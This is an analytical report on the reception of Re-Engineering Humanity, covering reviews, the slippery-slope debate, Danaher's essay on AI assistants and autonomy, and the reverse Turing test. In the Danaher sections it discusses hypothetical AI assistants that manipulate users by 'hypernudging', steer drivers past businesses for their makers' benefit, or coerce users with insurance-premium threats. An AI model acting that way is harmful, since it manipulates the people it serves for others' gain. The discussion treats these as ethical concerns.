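# Reception and criticism of Re-Engineering Humanity and the theory of techno-social engineering

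## What the book argues and who responded to it

In *Re-Engineering Humanity*, published by Cambridge University Press in April 2018, the law professor Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger argue that smart technology is training people to behave like simple machines. Frischmann was then at Villanova University in Pennsylvania and Selinger at the Rochester Institute of Technology in New York. People have long worried that tools diminish their users, and Frischmann and Selinger draw heavily on the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who in the 1970s attacked the assumption that computation can solve every human problem. They try to add a method for telling when a technology does this kind of damage and when it is merely convenient.

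The method is older than the collaboration. In September 2014 Frischmann, then at Cardozo School of Law in New York, circulated *Human-focused Turing tests*, which reversed Alan Turing's test. Turing had imagined a judge who exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer. If the judge could not tell which was which, the computer might deserve to count as intelligent. Frischmann asked instead when a person becomes indistinguishable from a machine. His motive, he explained in the Observer's *Can Technology Turn Humans Into Machines?*, was that people notice a technology's immediate harms but often do not stop to assess its subtle effects. Two years later, his *Thoughts on techno-social engineering of humans and the freedom to be off* added a concern with gradual change, arguing that people weigh the costs and benefits of each small step but do not look at the path they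 are on.

Selinger came to the subject through journalism. From 2012 he wrote short essays for *Wired*, *Forbes*, the *Huffington Post* and other outlets on particular products and habits, such as autocomplete, predictive shopping and automated walking. The acknowledgments list fifteen of these essays among the texts the book draws on directly. The book alternates between definitions and tests in the manner of a legal scholar and cases that a columnist might have picked, and reviewers have tended to respond to one or the other.

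### The argument in outline

The book's thesis is a series of linked claims, and a reader can accept some while doubting others. The first, taken from the media scholar John Culkin, is that people shape their tools and the tools then shape them. Frischmann and Selinger concede that this sounds banal and is much easier to state than to apply. They argue that smart, networked tools shape people continuously and on an unprecedented scale, because sensors in homes, streets, phones and clothing record what people do and the same systems then act on those records. They also argue that the companies that build these systems have reason to reward predictable behavior, and that people who live among them come to act like simple machines and lose important capacities, including common sense, the ability to relate to others, and free will.

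Frischmann and Selinger wait until late in the book to distinguish environments that make people act like machines only while they are inside them from environments that leave people acting that way afterward. A driver who obeys her navigation device on Monday and finds her own way on Tuesday has lost nothing important. The book's thesis depends on lasting effects, such as drivers losing the ability to find their own way, and evidence that people obey their devices does not by itself show that this happens.

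Techno-social engineering, as Frischmann and Selinger use the term, occurs where "technologies and social forces align and impact how we think, perceive, and act." They acknowledge that this has happened throughout human history, so calling something techno-social engineering is not in itself an objection to it. They considered "influence," "shape" and "manipulate" before choosing "engineer," because engineers design and use tools to reach chosen ends and because the word invites a comparison between designing a place and designing the people who live in it. A drawback of the word is that it suggests somebody with a plan, although technologies and social forces can align without anyone intending it. Frischmann and Selinger admit that they are often unsure whether others impose the problem on people or people bring it on themselves.

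They also cover a wide range of topics. On the TeachPrivacy blog, Selinger explained that they wrote about human beings rather than consumers, users or citizens because only that description fitted all their topics, from fitness trackers to fake news. This breadth lets them connect issues that lawyers usually treat separately, but it also means that a persuasive case about one technology lends little support to their claims about the next.

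Frischmann and Selinger define a simple machine as something that has been programmed and is fully predictable. It does not tire, has no biases and ignores the context of a problem. No actual device has to fit this description. In a later chapter they call it "an idealized construct" and allow that people could be compared with something else, such as other species. Resembling a simple machine is not always bad, since a person who calculates as quickly and accurately as a machine has a valuable skill, they write, and is no less human for it. They therefore treat the resemblance as a reason to look more closely, and they detect it with a reverse Turing test, a test of whether anyone could tell a person's behavior in a given environment from a machine's.

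### The example of satellite navigation

Frischmann and Selinger use satellite navigation throughout the book, and the example shows how their claims are meant to fit together. They take some of their evidence from an opponent, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who is a leading advocate of "nudges" (small changes to a setting that steer people's choices without removing any). Sunstein regards the navigation device as a model nudge because it helps drivers find a route and leaves them free to take another. Yet he grants that it has a drawback, since London taxi drivers who learn the city without such a device undergo physical changes in the brain, and people who rely on the device will not. This is the firmest evidence in the example, but it is narrower than it looks, because it concerns what taxi drivers gain by long study, and most motorists would never have memorized London anyway.

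Max Pfeiffer, a researcher at the University of Hanover, steered students left and right through a park by sending electric current through their sartorius muscles, which run down the thigh. He imagined that the technique might help runners, tourists, firefighters and older people who lose their way. He also told *Wired* that most of his volunteers wanted to check their email as they walked, once they no longer had to navigate. Frischmann and Selinger are more concerned with the email than with the electrodes. They argue that a person who hands over walking to free up attention treats the body as a burden to minimize, and that employers who learn that workers have spare attention will soon expect to use it.

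They also use navigation to illustrate gradual change. They suggest that people would have resisted apps that share their location with friends if these had been the first commercial use of location technology, but in-car navigation had already made it normal for a device to collect their location. The most disputed question about the book is whether such a sequence justifies a slippery slope argument.

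Frischmann and Selinger illustrate the loss of capacities with a thought experiment. Alice falls asleep in a taxi, and the driver leaves her at the wrong address. Common sense would once have told her to look around, read the street signs, judge whether the place was safe and ask somebody. Now she takes out her phone. When one of the authors put Alice's problem to people on Facebook and Twitter, many told her to order a car through Uber, and several had commented before anyone expressed surprise that nobody had suggested asking a passerby. The informal poll proves little, since ordering a car is sensible. Frischmann and Selinger focus on how Alice's reliance shifts from her own experience and other people to a device and the company behind it. If technology solved every everyday problem this way, they reason, people would have no occasion to develop common sense for solving them. They acknowledge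 that their argument does not explain how small substitutions add up to a general loss.

They also print a good objection from a reader, who told them that with satellite navigation she drives to places she would otherwise avoid, on long highway trips or errands in Newark, and that these trips may develop her common sense in a different way. The authors accept that common sense is flexible enough to develop in this way, and that it is hard to say when, if ever, a person with fully automated navigation has stopped thinking, because she may be thinking about something else.

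The example shows a tool changing its users and makes the decay of one skill plausible. It is weak support for the claim about rewards for predictable behavior, because a driver who ignores the device simply gets a new route. The authors support that claim mainly with the example of media platforms that earn money or data from each click, and even there they present the effect on users as a hypothesis.

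### Endorsements, notices and reviews

The first responses came before the book was published. In *Reverse Turing Tests* (2016), an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher called Frischmann's 2014 paper fascinating. The endorsements at publication were warm. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet, found the book's perspective "pragmatic if somewhat dystopic" in an endorsement on Cambridge University Press's page for *Re-Engineering Humanity*. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, placed the book in the tradition of Neil Postman, Jacques Ellul and Marshall McLuhan, three twentieth-century critics of media and technology, and considered it the decade's most powerful account of its subject. Helen Nissenbaum, known for her theory of privacy, agreed with the authors that phones, trackers and online profiles give far less than they take. The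 writers Astra Taylor and Douglas Rushkoff praised the book without reservation.

Press notices offer fewer independent judgments of the book than their number suggests, because some of the praise repeats the same few sentences. The Economist's *Is technology re-engineering humanity?* is an interview with Frischmann followed by an excerpt from the book, and the lines that the publisher lists as a review come from the introduction to it. John Naughton, in the *Guardian*, called the book startling and thoughtful, then described it in almost the same words as the Economist, including the fear that people will lose their capacity for "judgment, discrimination and self-sufficiency." Rushkoff's endorsement also appears in the Economist's introduction. Another line of it reappears, barely altered, in the abstract of *Are You Scared of Humanity Re-engineering?* (2022), an approving review by two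 authors at Lviv Polytechnic in Ukraine. Jeramie Scott's notice in the newsletter *Epic Alert* ends with a sentence that Scott credits to Frischmann and Selinger, but which the technology writer Nicholas Carr wrote for the foreword.

Adam Riggio gave the book its most searching review in *Humanity's Halting Problem* (2018). Riggio judged the book's explanation of Silicon Valley's data-driven business model to be its greatest success, but faulted the slippery slope image and complained that the boldest remedies get only a few pages. Ignas Kalpokas, a political theorist who reviewed the book for the LSE Review of Books, thought one could argue either way about whether it is too alarmist, but leaned toward saying it is not. Kalpokas regretted that the authors call for a "new humanism" without developing the idea. Nancy Kim, a contract law scholar writing for Jotwell in June 2019, found the argument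 about click-to-contract (making a binding agreement with a click, usually without reading it) compelling.

Two journals concerned with science and religion also reviewed the book in 2019. One reviewer found the warning carefully argued but the view too narrow. The reviewer said that Frischmann and Selinger note that people resist manipulation but don't develop the point, leave out the joy people take in working with computers, and don't engage with existing empirical research on the effects of internet use. The complaint about evidence is hard to dismiss, because Frischmann and Selinger write that they "have yet to run this experiment formally" about their own test for online contracts, and that their hypothesis about students who grow used to surveillance "requires empirical testing." The other reviewer called the analysis insightful and asked why religion, a possible source of resistance,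 plays no part in it.

Publishers choose praise for their pages, so the quotations there are an incomplete guide to the book's reception. Cambridge prints the first two sentences of Riggio's review, which describe the book's subject, but none of the criticism that follows. Some of the people who responded to the book also had ties to its authors. In the acknowledgments, the authors thank Carr, Wu, Kim and Danaher for their help, as well as the historian Lara Freidenfelds and the technology writer Doc Searls, whose favorable notices the publisher quotes. Danaher also supplied a diagram for the book and hosted the authors' interview on the New Books Network podcast. Such ties are ordinary in a small field, where the people best able to judge a manuscript are often the people who later discuss the book, but they mean that these responses are not wholly independent of it.

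The acknowledgments do not mention Riggio, Kalpokas or the two reviewers in the journals of science and religion. All four praised something and had a substantial complaint, whereas Kim objected only to one "abstruse" passage. That contrast may mean little, because contributors to Jotwell, in full *The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)*, write about work they admire. Endorsements also seldom contain complaints, whoever writes them. Nissenbaum, Rushkoff and Taylor were about as generous as Wu, and the acknowledgments do not mention them either. Danaher, whom the authors do thank, has criticized their argument about outsourcing.

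Scholars have continued to cite the book. Cambridge counted 189 citing works in May 2026, a respectable number for a study that spans law and philosophy. Some of those works may dispute the book or mention it only in passing, so the count does not show how many agree with it.

Frischmann and Selinger do not appear to have answered any named reviewer point by point. This report therefore has to take their side of each dispute from objections they anticipated in the book and from later restatements, such as the chapter where they describe the simple machine as one baseline among several.

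## Whether the book is too pessimistic

Frischmann and Selinger predict that monitoring and control will spread gradually, because each step people accept makes the next one seem normal. They call this techno-social engineering creep. Readers disagree about how gloomy the prediction is. UnHerd called the book "rather dystopian," while Donald Clark (2020), in the blog review *Re-engineering Humanity by Brett Frischmann and Evan Seliger*, called it "mildly dystopian." Kalpokas conceded that the talk of a slippery slope may at first seem "unabashedly alarmist," but thought Frischmann and Selinger support it well with examples from home, school and work.

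Whether the book is too pessimistic depends on how much its examples can prove. Re-Engineering Humanity follows the fitness tracker, which takes up most of the first chapter, through more stages than any other example.

### The fitness tracker, step by step

The example begins with a seemingly harmless rule at Oral Roberts University, which drew press attention in 2016. The rule required students to buy and wear a Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps, for their physical education class. The device also recorded whether they reached 150 minutes of raised heart rate a week, and the results counted for up to a fifth of the grade. The university had long collected similar information, which students wrote down by hand. It had clear policies and consent forms, and it let students opt out. A representative of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, saw no privacy problem as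 long as the device did not record location.

Frischmann and Selinger think this comparison leaves out what the paper log did for students. A student who has jogged for 21 minutes must decide whether to write down 21, round down to 20 or claim 30. In deciding, she thinks about honesty and about how she will look to her teacher. The Fitbit removes the decision, and it sends her data to outside companies as well as to the university. They propose a mild change, which would let the university keep the tracker but have students write about the data in a journal.

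The next step is habituation, which Re-Engineering Humanity illustrates with a story about one author's son. The first grader came home delighted because his school had picked him to wear an activity watch. The school district, which had a $1.5 million grant for physical education, asked the children to keep the watches on for nine days, even in bed and in the shower. Its letter to parents did not mention opting out. A parent who wanted to refuse had to disappoint an excited child and have an awkward conversation with the school, and nearly everyone took part. The book suggests that such programs may teach children to accept constant monitoring by distant authorities.

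Other institutions then find uses for the same kind of data. Insurers want to set their rates by it, and more than 70 large American companies had already started programs similar to the one at Oral Roberts. *Re-Engineering Humanity* also cites the philosopher Gordon Hull and the law professor Frank Pasquale, who noticed that workplace wellness programs survive even though they have routinely failed to improve health or reduce medical costs. Hull and Pasquale concluded that the programs instead serve to train employees to see illness as a personal failing that costs their employer money.

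Finally, Frischmann and Selinger expect parents to accept each upgrade in school monitoring more easily than the one before. They imagine a school board that has used activity watches for a few years and now proposes sensors that read brain activity, so that teachers can see who is paying attention. Fourth, fifth and sixth graders who already have the watches would wear the sensors first, and the program would cover every pupil within two years. A later version would feed the readings into teaching software.

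These steps are not equally well supported. The programs at Oral Roberts and in the school district are real, while the brain sensors are imaginary. The argument relies on habituation to lead from one to the other, and the authors concede that they have not tested it. The spread of such programs to employers helps their case less than it seems to. Most of the adults in those companies' programs had left school before any school gave out activity watches, so employers evidently did not need a workforce that had learned to accept monitoring in childhood.

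The story of the watches also supports both sides. When the father wrote to the superintendent and called the program "child surveillance," people who had seen nothing wrong with it became uneasy. However used to monitoring they had become, a blunt description could still disturb them. But very little changed afterward, because most people thought better disclosure and informed consent would solve the problem.

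Clark found the case for surveillance creep "weakly argued" and complained that the authors ignore the benefits of trackers in favor of a privacy worry that few people would share. The charge that they ignore the benefits is overstated, since they accept that the watches may reduce obesity and say outright that they do not want schools to reject them. If few people share the worry, that may be because the devices are harmless or because people have got used to them, and it is impossible to tell which from their indifference alone. A researcher could compare children who wore trackers at school with similar children who did not, and ask both groups years later whether they would let an employer or insurer monitor them. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the authors' claim in this way, or to have tested their wider thesis about outsourcing.

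### Whether the slope is a fallacy

Riggio objected to the phrase "slippery slope", calling it "a textbook logical fallacy" that treats distinct actions as one. The economist Richard Thaler, who developed the idea of nudges with Sunstein, had earlier mocked what he called "slope-mongering" and wanted people to judge each proposal on its merits.

Frischmann and Selinger devote their third chapter to this kind of criticism, so they answered the logical part of Riggio's objection before he made it. They agree that many slippery slope arguments are bad, such as the claim that a ban on assault rifles would lead to a ban on nearly all guns, then to the loss of other constitutional rights and then to the end of democracy. Anyone who argues this way leaves out how each event would cause the next. They think a good slippery slope argument includes a plausible mechanism for each step and a reason to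 take it seriously.

They also think Thaler's advice is flawed, because people who judge each step separately may approve a sequence they would have rejected as a whole. They compare this to herders sharing a pasture, who each gain by adding another sheep but together ruin the grass. The comparison shows that a series of sensible decisions can end badly, but not that decisions about fitness trackers form such a series.

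An argument that states a mechanism at each step escapes the charge of fallacy. It separates the actions that Riggio says it merges, and a critic can attack one link without denying the others. Its conclusion may still be improbable. If a slippery slope has four steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following the one before, the chance of reaching the bottom is about 41 percent. If each step has an even chance, the figure falls to about 6 percent. Frischmann and Selinger offer no such estimates. Habituation matters so much to their argument because it is supposed to keep the odds high at every step, but it is also the mechanism for which they have the least evidence.

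Riggio considered the image of a slippery slope more damaging than the logic, because it shows a person stumbling toward an inevitable end and so hides people's capacity to resist. Here, too, the third chapter is more careful than the criticism suggests. It mainly uses the phrase "slippery-sloped path," in which gravity stands for the pursuit of efficiency, productivity and happiness, and friction for whatever slows society down, such as cultural resistance, competing values or public institutions. The path becomes slippery when something reduces the friction, for instance when people grow complacent, but this need not happen, and there are other paths.

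Frischmann and Selinger are not technological determinists, who believe that technology sets the course of society whatever people choose. They write that inventors cannot always determine how people will use an invention, and that the patterns of gain and loss that follow new tools "aren't uniform or inevitable." They use their own term, engineered determinism, for the overconfident belief that society can build a perfectly optimized world, and they warn against trying to build one.

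Frischmann and Selinger do not always keep to this careful version. They insist that "downward" implies no judgment about where the path leads, but they open the same chapter by saying that it leads to "a rather bleak world." Riggio also counted the phrase "this slippery slope that we are on" at least four times in the book's conclusion, where readers are likely to look for its message. Riggio's complaint about inevitability is fair as a criticism of how they sum up their argument, but not of how they first make it.

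### The path of least resistance

Riggio objected most strongly that the image of a slope leaves out the businesses that build these systems and profit from them. Riggio proposed replacing it with the "path of least resistance," a concept taken from the media theorist Paul Virilio. People try to avoid unnecessary effort and stress in their daily routines. Technology companies build tools that make one way of doing things easier than the others, spread them to whole populations with the help of governments and schools, and earn money from what people do with them. Riggio thought people would be better able to resist if they could see who was doing this and who benefited.

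Frischmann and Selinger call the companies "our leading techno-social engineers" and argue that a firm that supplies schools cheaply is paying for access to children's minds. But they also describe "us vs. them" as an ideological trap, because people buy the devices, strap them to their children and accept the terms without reading them. In their metaphor, the force that pulls society down the path is a set of ideas about efficiency and happiness, so no company has to pull. Riggio is right that this makes it hard to say whom to oppose.

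Riggio's concept explains well why people take a given step, but less well why one step should lead to another. In the school district, accepting the watch took no effort, while refusing it took two difficult conversations. But someone who always takes the easiest option will accept a brain sensor whenever that is the easiest option, whether or not she once wore an activity watch. The creep argument also depends on the watch changing what she is willing to accept. The school district is also an awkward example of corporate greed, since the officials who chose the watches were spending a federal grant to make children healthier.

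### Danaher on autonomy

Frischmann and Selinger believe that people lose a good deal by handing tasks to machines. If people lost little, creep would matter much less. Frischmann and Selinger list six effects of outsourcing: people become more passive, have less control over what they do, bear less responsibility for it, understand less of how it works, feel more detached from it and come to depend on the machine.

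Danaher tested claims of this kind in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018). He defined an AI assistant as any program that pursues a goal its user has set, such as finding a restaurant or planning a trip. He listed Frischmann's 2014 paper on reversed Turing tests among the works that call outsourcing tasks to such programs dehumanizing. He concluded that critics have raised legitimate concerns but no "knockdown objections." The paper covers only people who use assistants for their own purposes, so it does not address a university that makes its students wear a tracker.

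Danaher accepts some of the effects on Frischmann and Selinger's list. If he tells his partner that he has vacuumed when a robot did it, he is not entitled to feel proud. He doubts that this matters, because the robot leaves him time for things that do. The threat to autonomy is more serious, and he assesses it with three conditions from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. An autonomous choice needs a rationale that the chooser can understand (rationality), an adequate range of valuable options (optionality), and freedom from coercion and manipulation (independence). He is mainly responding to the scientist David Krakauer and the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, but his reasoning applies equally to Frischmann and Selinger.

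Danaher argues that assistants need not undermine rationality, even though users often cannot find out why an assistant recommends one thing over another. Users can still understand their own reasons for relying on it, and they can think about its suggestions when it makes several. The rationality condition fails only if people defer so automatically that they stop deciding to defer. Assistants may even help with optionality, because people who face thousands of films or songs can get stuck, and a program that narrows the list makes choosing easier. Danaher notes, however, that the evidence on whether too much choice paralyzes people is mixed.

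Independence is the hardest condition to satisfy. Assistants can nudge people, and the legal scholar Karen Yeung has pointed out that they can do so continually, adjusting the options as they learn how a person behaves, which she calls "hypernudging." Danaher considers it a difference of degree from ordinary nudging and argues that people's preferences were never wholly their own, because culture and circumstance have always shaped them. He adds that for centuries the Church restricted the choices of ordinary Europeans more than any technology company does now. He accepts that individuals could not protect themselves if somebody used hypernudging for harmful ends, and that this would call for regulation.

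The historical point counts against the idea that people chose freely until smartphones arrived. It is a weaker objection to Frischmann and Selinger, who say themselves that techno-social engineering is as old as humanity and object to its present scale. The Church's greater power in the past also does not show that the people under it were autonomous.

Danaher thinks outright coercion is unlikely, but he gives an example of what would count: a health assistant that threatens its user with higher insurance premiums for ignoring its advice. He presumes that such cases will be "reasonably obvious when they arise." *Re-Engineering Humanity* foresees a similar future for the fitness tracker, but predicts that people will by then find it normal. On that view, a customer who pays more for walking less will see an ordinary pricing scheme, whereas Danaher expects people to object. The dispute about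 autonomy therefore also depends on whether people become habituated, which has not been tested.

Danaher also warns against a "narrative of helplessness," arguing that no law obliges anyone to use an assistant and that people are the best judges of whether a choice has made them happy. Re-Engineering Humanity anticipates both points. It says that connecting to smart systems is already "almost a practical necessity," which is truer of a student who needs the grade than of somebody choosing a film. It also borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Clark complained that the book brings up this machine constantly, but it is useful here. A person inside it would sincerely report being happy, so such reports cannot show that people are running their own lives.

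### Automated affection and automatic thought

Danaher answered Selinger most directly about messages between partners. Selinger had criticized apps such as BroApp, which sends affectionate texts on a man's behalf so that he can spend more time with his friends, partly because he considered them deceptive. Danaher replied that deception usually requires an intention to mislead, and that a person can automate a message and still mean it. He imagined asking his phone on Monday to send his partner three loving texts at random times during the week. The words would be true, but his partner might well assume that he was thinking of her when each text arrived, and he would have set up the schedule knowing that he might not be.

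Selinger's other objection is that some messages are valuable because the sender is consciously attending to the other person, and having a program send them removes that value. Danaher called this "a more formidable objection" and thought it came about as close as anyone could get to an in-principle case against using assistants for some purposes. He accepted Selinger's main point about intimate messages but denied that it extends to outsourcing in general. A text saying that one has arrived safely, for example, is useful because it is true, no matter who or what sends it. When a message matters both for its content and for the attention behind it, he advised people to write it themselves at least some of the time.

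Danaher then raised a difficulty for anyone who objects to automation because it bypasses conscious thought. Much of what people do already bypasses it. Experienced drivers don't think about every movement of the car as learners must, and somebody who hears "I love you" may say it back without thinking. If it is wrong to let an app reply, it seems equally wrong to reply out of habit, yet few people worry about habits. Danaher called this the paradox of internal automaticity.

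He saw three possible responses to the paradox. Critics could accept that thoughtless habits are just as bad. They could argue that people control their own habits more than they control a company's software. Or they could favor habits by default because habits have deeper roots in biology and culture. He found none of these fully satisfying. He replied to the argument about control that habits can also come from outside, as when people in a hierarchical society defer automatically to their supposed superiors. He thought the paradox made some of the critics' objections "a little bit blunter" but was not fatal to their case.

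Bauer and Dubljević, rather than Frischmann or Selinger, replied in *AI Assistants and the Paradox of Internal Automaticity* (2020). They denied that internal and external automaticity are equivalent, arguing that a large degree of the internal kind is good because it is essential to people's sense of autonomy, and that the same is not true of the external kind. People can approve of their own habits on reflection, and they acquire others from society or through evolution. A navigation assistant, by contrast, may send a trusting driver past a particular business because its maker has a contract to do so. Bauer and Dubljević agreed with Danaher that people should weigh the risks of assistants against the rewards, but they expected the risks to be greater.

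Frischmann and Selinger had already described a similar difference, though not in answer to Danaher. They admire the experienced driver who sings along to the radio and handles the car without thinking, unlike the beginner who has to deliberate about everything, so they don't object to automatic behavior as such. Their list of effects helps explain why, since practice has made this driver more capable and less dependent, whereas a passenger in a self-driving car may never learn to drive. The list is less useful for Danaher's example of deference, because a person who bows to her superiors without thinking has outsourced nothing to a device, yet other people still control what she does.

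## Whether the reverse Turing test gives a usable standard

Frischmann and Selinger need a way to distinguish an experienced driver, who steers without thinking but has lost nothing, from someone who can no longer think a task through. They use the reverse Turing test. In Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. Turing predicted in 1950 that by 2000 judges would be right no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes.

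In Frischmann's version of the test, an experimenter chooses a trait typical of machines, fixes the environment in which people and machines will respond, and asks an observer to tell them apart. A person passes when the observer mistakes her for a machine, so passing is usually not a good result.

Other writers use the name "reverse Turing test" for different tests. *Turing Test and the Practice of Law* (2020) lists one in which the judge looks for the human instead of the machine, and another in which a person pretends to be the machine. Frischmann and Selinger rule out pretending because anyone can imitate a car by saying nothing. They would tell the human participants to be themselves and ask the machine's programmer not to outsmart the observer. The request to the programmer resembles a condition of Turing's own test. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025),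 a machine qualified for that test only if nobody had engineered it specifically to pass.

The environment can largely determine whether a person seems like a machine. Turing allowed only typed answers so that a machine's looks and voice would not give it away, but the same restriction can make a person seem mechanical. At the Loebner competition, an annual Turing test, judges mistook a woman named Cynthia Clay for a computer three times, and at least one of them reasoned that no human could know so much about Shakespeare. In 2014 a *New York Times* writer suspected that an American Express call center representative was a computer, until the representative mentioned being in India. Frischmann and Selinger think the center's scripts may have contributed to the mistake. These cases are the closest their account comes to test results, and Clay's shows that being mistaken for a machine can reveal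 little about a person, since the only unusual thing about her was how much she knew.

Frischmann and Selinger therefore divide the procedure into two steps. An observer first identifies a remarkable person, and someone must then evaluate what the result means. The computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford had complained that Turing's test makes everyone start over as soon as a machine passes, but Frischmann and Selinger regard that as its chief virtue. They do not always keep to this modest position. When they introduce the simple machine (programmed and fully predictable) as their baseline, they write that a person's passing makes it reasonable to infer "that something meaningful has been lost because of the engineered environment." Four pages later, they describe a person who passes the arithmetic test and has lost nothing.

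### The four criteria

The arithmetic test comes first in Frischmann's 2014 paper and in the book. The observer sends calculations that get harder, from adding single digits to finding square roots. Most people soon tire and make mistakes. Someone who kept pace with the machine for five or ten minutes would pass. *Learning to Play* (2026) uses the same example in discussing machines, and describes doing complicated sums quickly and correctly as intelligent but not human behavior.

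In the random number test, each participant produces a number every five seconds for ten minutes while the observer tries to predict the next one. A computer typically calculates its numbers from a starting value by a fixed rule, so an observer who knows both can predict them. People are predictable for other reasons, such as avoiding a number they have just used or having favorites.

In his 2016 essay, Danaher treated these two tests as a proof of concept and thought that passing them would probably reveal nothing of deeper metaphysical or moral significance. A person whose numbers look like a computer's may just know a lot about randomness. Danaher found common sense and rationality more interesting. His view gives the test little independent support, because Frischmann had already said in the abstract of the 2014 paper that only common sense and rationality bear on what it means to be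 human. Danaher wrote the essay to explain the paper and accompany an interview with Frischmann, and did not set out to challenge it.

Frischmann and Selinger take their definition of common sense from the philosopher Gerald Erion, who describes it as the knowledge and skills, including language, that nearly all adults share and use in everyday life. Erion built on René Descartes, who thought people could always identify machines by their failure at language and at tasks any adult can do. A person would pass this test by showing no common sense over a long period and in many situations. Frischmann and Selinger admit that this is hard to imagine, since common sense adapts to how people live.

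They worry more about where common sense comes from. People need shared knowledge and regular contact to develop it, and technology could interfere with both. They imagine a man called Bob, whose community receives so many updates about everyday life that people pay attention only to extraordinary events and stop learning from one another how to handle ordinary ones. One of their students, Clement Lee, suggested a sharper standard, that people become most like machines when they can no longer fall back on common sense after everything else has failed. A researcher could test that by taking away a person's phone in an unfamiliar part of town.

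Rationality is the strangest of the four criteria, because the machine-like person is the one who chooses well. Frischmann and Selinger use the economist's sense, in which a rational person does whatever best serves her goals with the means she has. The observer sets choice problems that people get wrong in predictable ways, as decades of experiments have found. People read context into a problem, fall back on biases or do something for its symbolic value, while a simple machine does none of this. In Quartz's *Instead of asking, "are robots becoming more human?" we need to ask "are humans becoming more robotic?"*, Frischmann says that if an environment made people always perfectly rational, they would behave like machines in a worrying way.

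This view has some support. Danaher pointed out that people's biases are often essential to conduct that others find morally and socially acceptable. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, on whom Frischmann and Selinger rely, reports that the economist's model best fits creatures with little freedom of action, such as subsistence farmers, firms in competitive markets and animals surrounded by predators. People with more freedom pursue more complicated goals and so violate the model more often. A pigeon can fit the model better than a person, which Stanovich does not consider a merit.

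But in one of Danaher's own examples, the result of the test depends on whether the observer knows why people act as they do. Many American employers automatically enroll workers in a retirement plan and raise their contributions over time unless they object. The workers save as a rational planner would, but they do so out of inertia, a human failing. An observer who saw only their savings would call them machine-like, but one who knew why they saved would not. Frischmann and Selinger measure rationality by how far choices depart from the model, whatever the cause, although they also quote the scholar Oscar Gandy, who says that "rationality" usually refers to the process of deciding.

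### A hundred clicks

Frischmann and Selinger think people would routinely pass the rationality test when they click to accept a contract, but passing would not show why they clicked. Suppose, in an example that is not from the book, that a woman comes across 100 online contracts and clicks "agree" on all of them. A short script would do the same, and an observer who saw only the clicks could not tell the woman from the script. She may have lost the ability to deliberate, or she may have sensibly chosen not to read terms that she cannot change.

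The authors accept much of the second explanation. They say that clicking is completely rational and that reading the terms would be a waste of time. They also allow that being able to stop thinking at will might be useful. But they argue that rational behavior can also be scripted, and give the example of people exchanging pleasantries.

In their fifth chapter, Frischmann and Selinger respond to people who say they chose not to read online contracts, which was also the two writers' own first reaction. On this view, a person decided at some point to click through most contracts, think about one occasionally, and trust courts, journalists and other customers to catch the worst terms. Frischmann and Selinger reply that people cannot say when they made this decision, that introspection is a poor guide to why people act, and that a designer can make a click feel like a choice. To the objection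 that hardly anyone read paper contracts either, they answer that a person who skips the fine print of a mortgage still thinks about the price, whereas an online service often appears to cost nothing.

These replies cast doubt on the woman's account of herself, but they don't show that she has lost anything. If introspection cannot establish whether she made a decision, neither can her clicks. The point about mortgages helps her case, since it suggests that she still deliberates when she can see what is at stake. Frischmann and Selinger go further and propose that fast, automatic thinking in this setting amounts to not thinking, because it follows a script, but this settles by definition what the test was supposed to determine.

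Clicking "I agree" on online contracts is poor evidence that people have lost the capacity to deliberate, because the sensible response and the automatic one are the same. A better test would use a situation in which they differ. For example, after a hundred routine contracts, an experimenter could show a participant a button that reads "I agree to pay $500". If she stops, she can still deliberate.

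*Reversing Turing*, a 2020 essay by Frischmann and Selinger, describes such a situation. Annoyed by birthday greetings on Facebook, Frischmann changed his listed birthday to a random date in midsummer. Six months later the greetings arrived again, including two from close relatives who knew his real birthday. Anyone who relied on memory would have ignored the prompt. This is weak evidence, since the two relatives may have been careless and Frischmann does not say how many others knew the date and stayed silent. He asks whether it was a single mistake. Still, the test distinguishes obeying a prompt from thinking, which the contract example cannot do.

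A better design would still need a threshold. Suppose the woman stops to think about contracts at random, on average once in every hundred. The chance that she clicks through any particular hundred without stopping is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. Using a perfect score as the threshold would therefore catch many people who follow the very strategy that the authors doubt. Over 500 contracts the chance falls below 1 percent, so a longer test would identify her habits more reliably. But the threshold also depends on how often a person ought to stop and think, which no amount of data can establish.

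Frischmann and Selinger give no figure. When they discuss people who let a device steer them through the world, they doubt that anyone could design a suitable test without some idea of what the user is thinking. This is a large concession, since the appeal of Turing's test was that it let people judge intelligence from behavior, without access to anyone's mind.

Even if the woman were unable to deliberate about contracts at all, it would be unclear whether technology was responsible. She may never have read a contract on paper, and the law that makes her click binding may have discouraged her more than the button did. Frischmann and Selinger acknowledge that their tests may measure "the combined effect of humans and environments." To separate the two, a researcher would have to compare people with different amounts of exposure to the technology, or the same people before and after exposure,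 and test them away from the screen. Frischmann and Selinger rightly ask whether clicking affects how people behave in the rest of their lives, but they leave the question open.

They were still arguing for a test two years after the book appeared. *Reversing Turing* refers to "the absence of an established framework" for assessing these effects, and Project Syndicate's page *Evan Selinger* summarizes the essay as a proposal for detecting whether technology is eroding fundamental human attributes. The essay says that clicking "I agree" arguably shows a lack of common sense, whereas the book considered the same click machine-like because it was perfectly rational. An experimenter would need to know whether to measure a lack of common sense or perfect rationality.

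### What today's machines do to the criteria

Danaher's diagram for the book contrasts humans, who have access to "collective folk wisdom," with machines, which lack it. That contrast is less convincing now. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) observes that large language models appear to give meaningful answers to whatever anyone says to them, which Descartes thought inconceivable. Machines now hold open conversations and handle much everyday reasoning. An observer who compared people with one of these models might mistake a person for a machine because she showed common sense.

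The simple machine avoids this problem because it is an idealization and does not improve when real machines do. It also suits the authors' concern, which Frischmann described to UnHerd as "the engineering of unintelligent humans" rather than intelligent machines.

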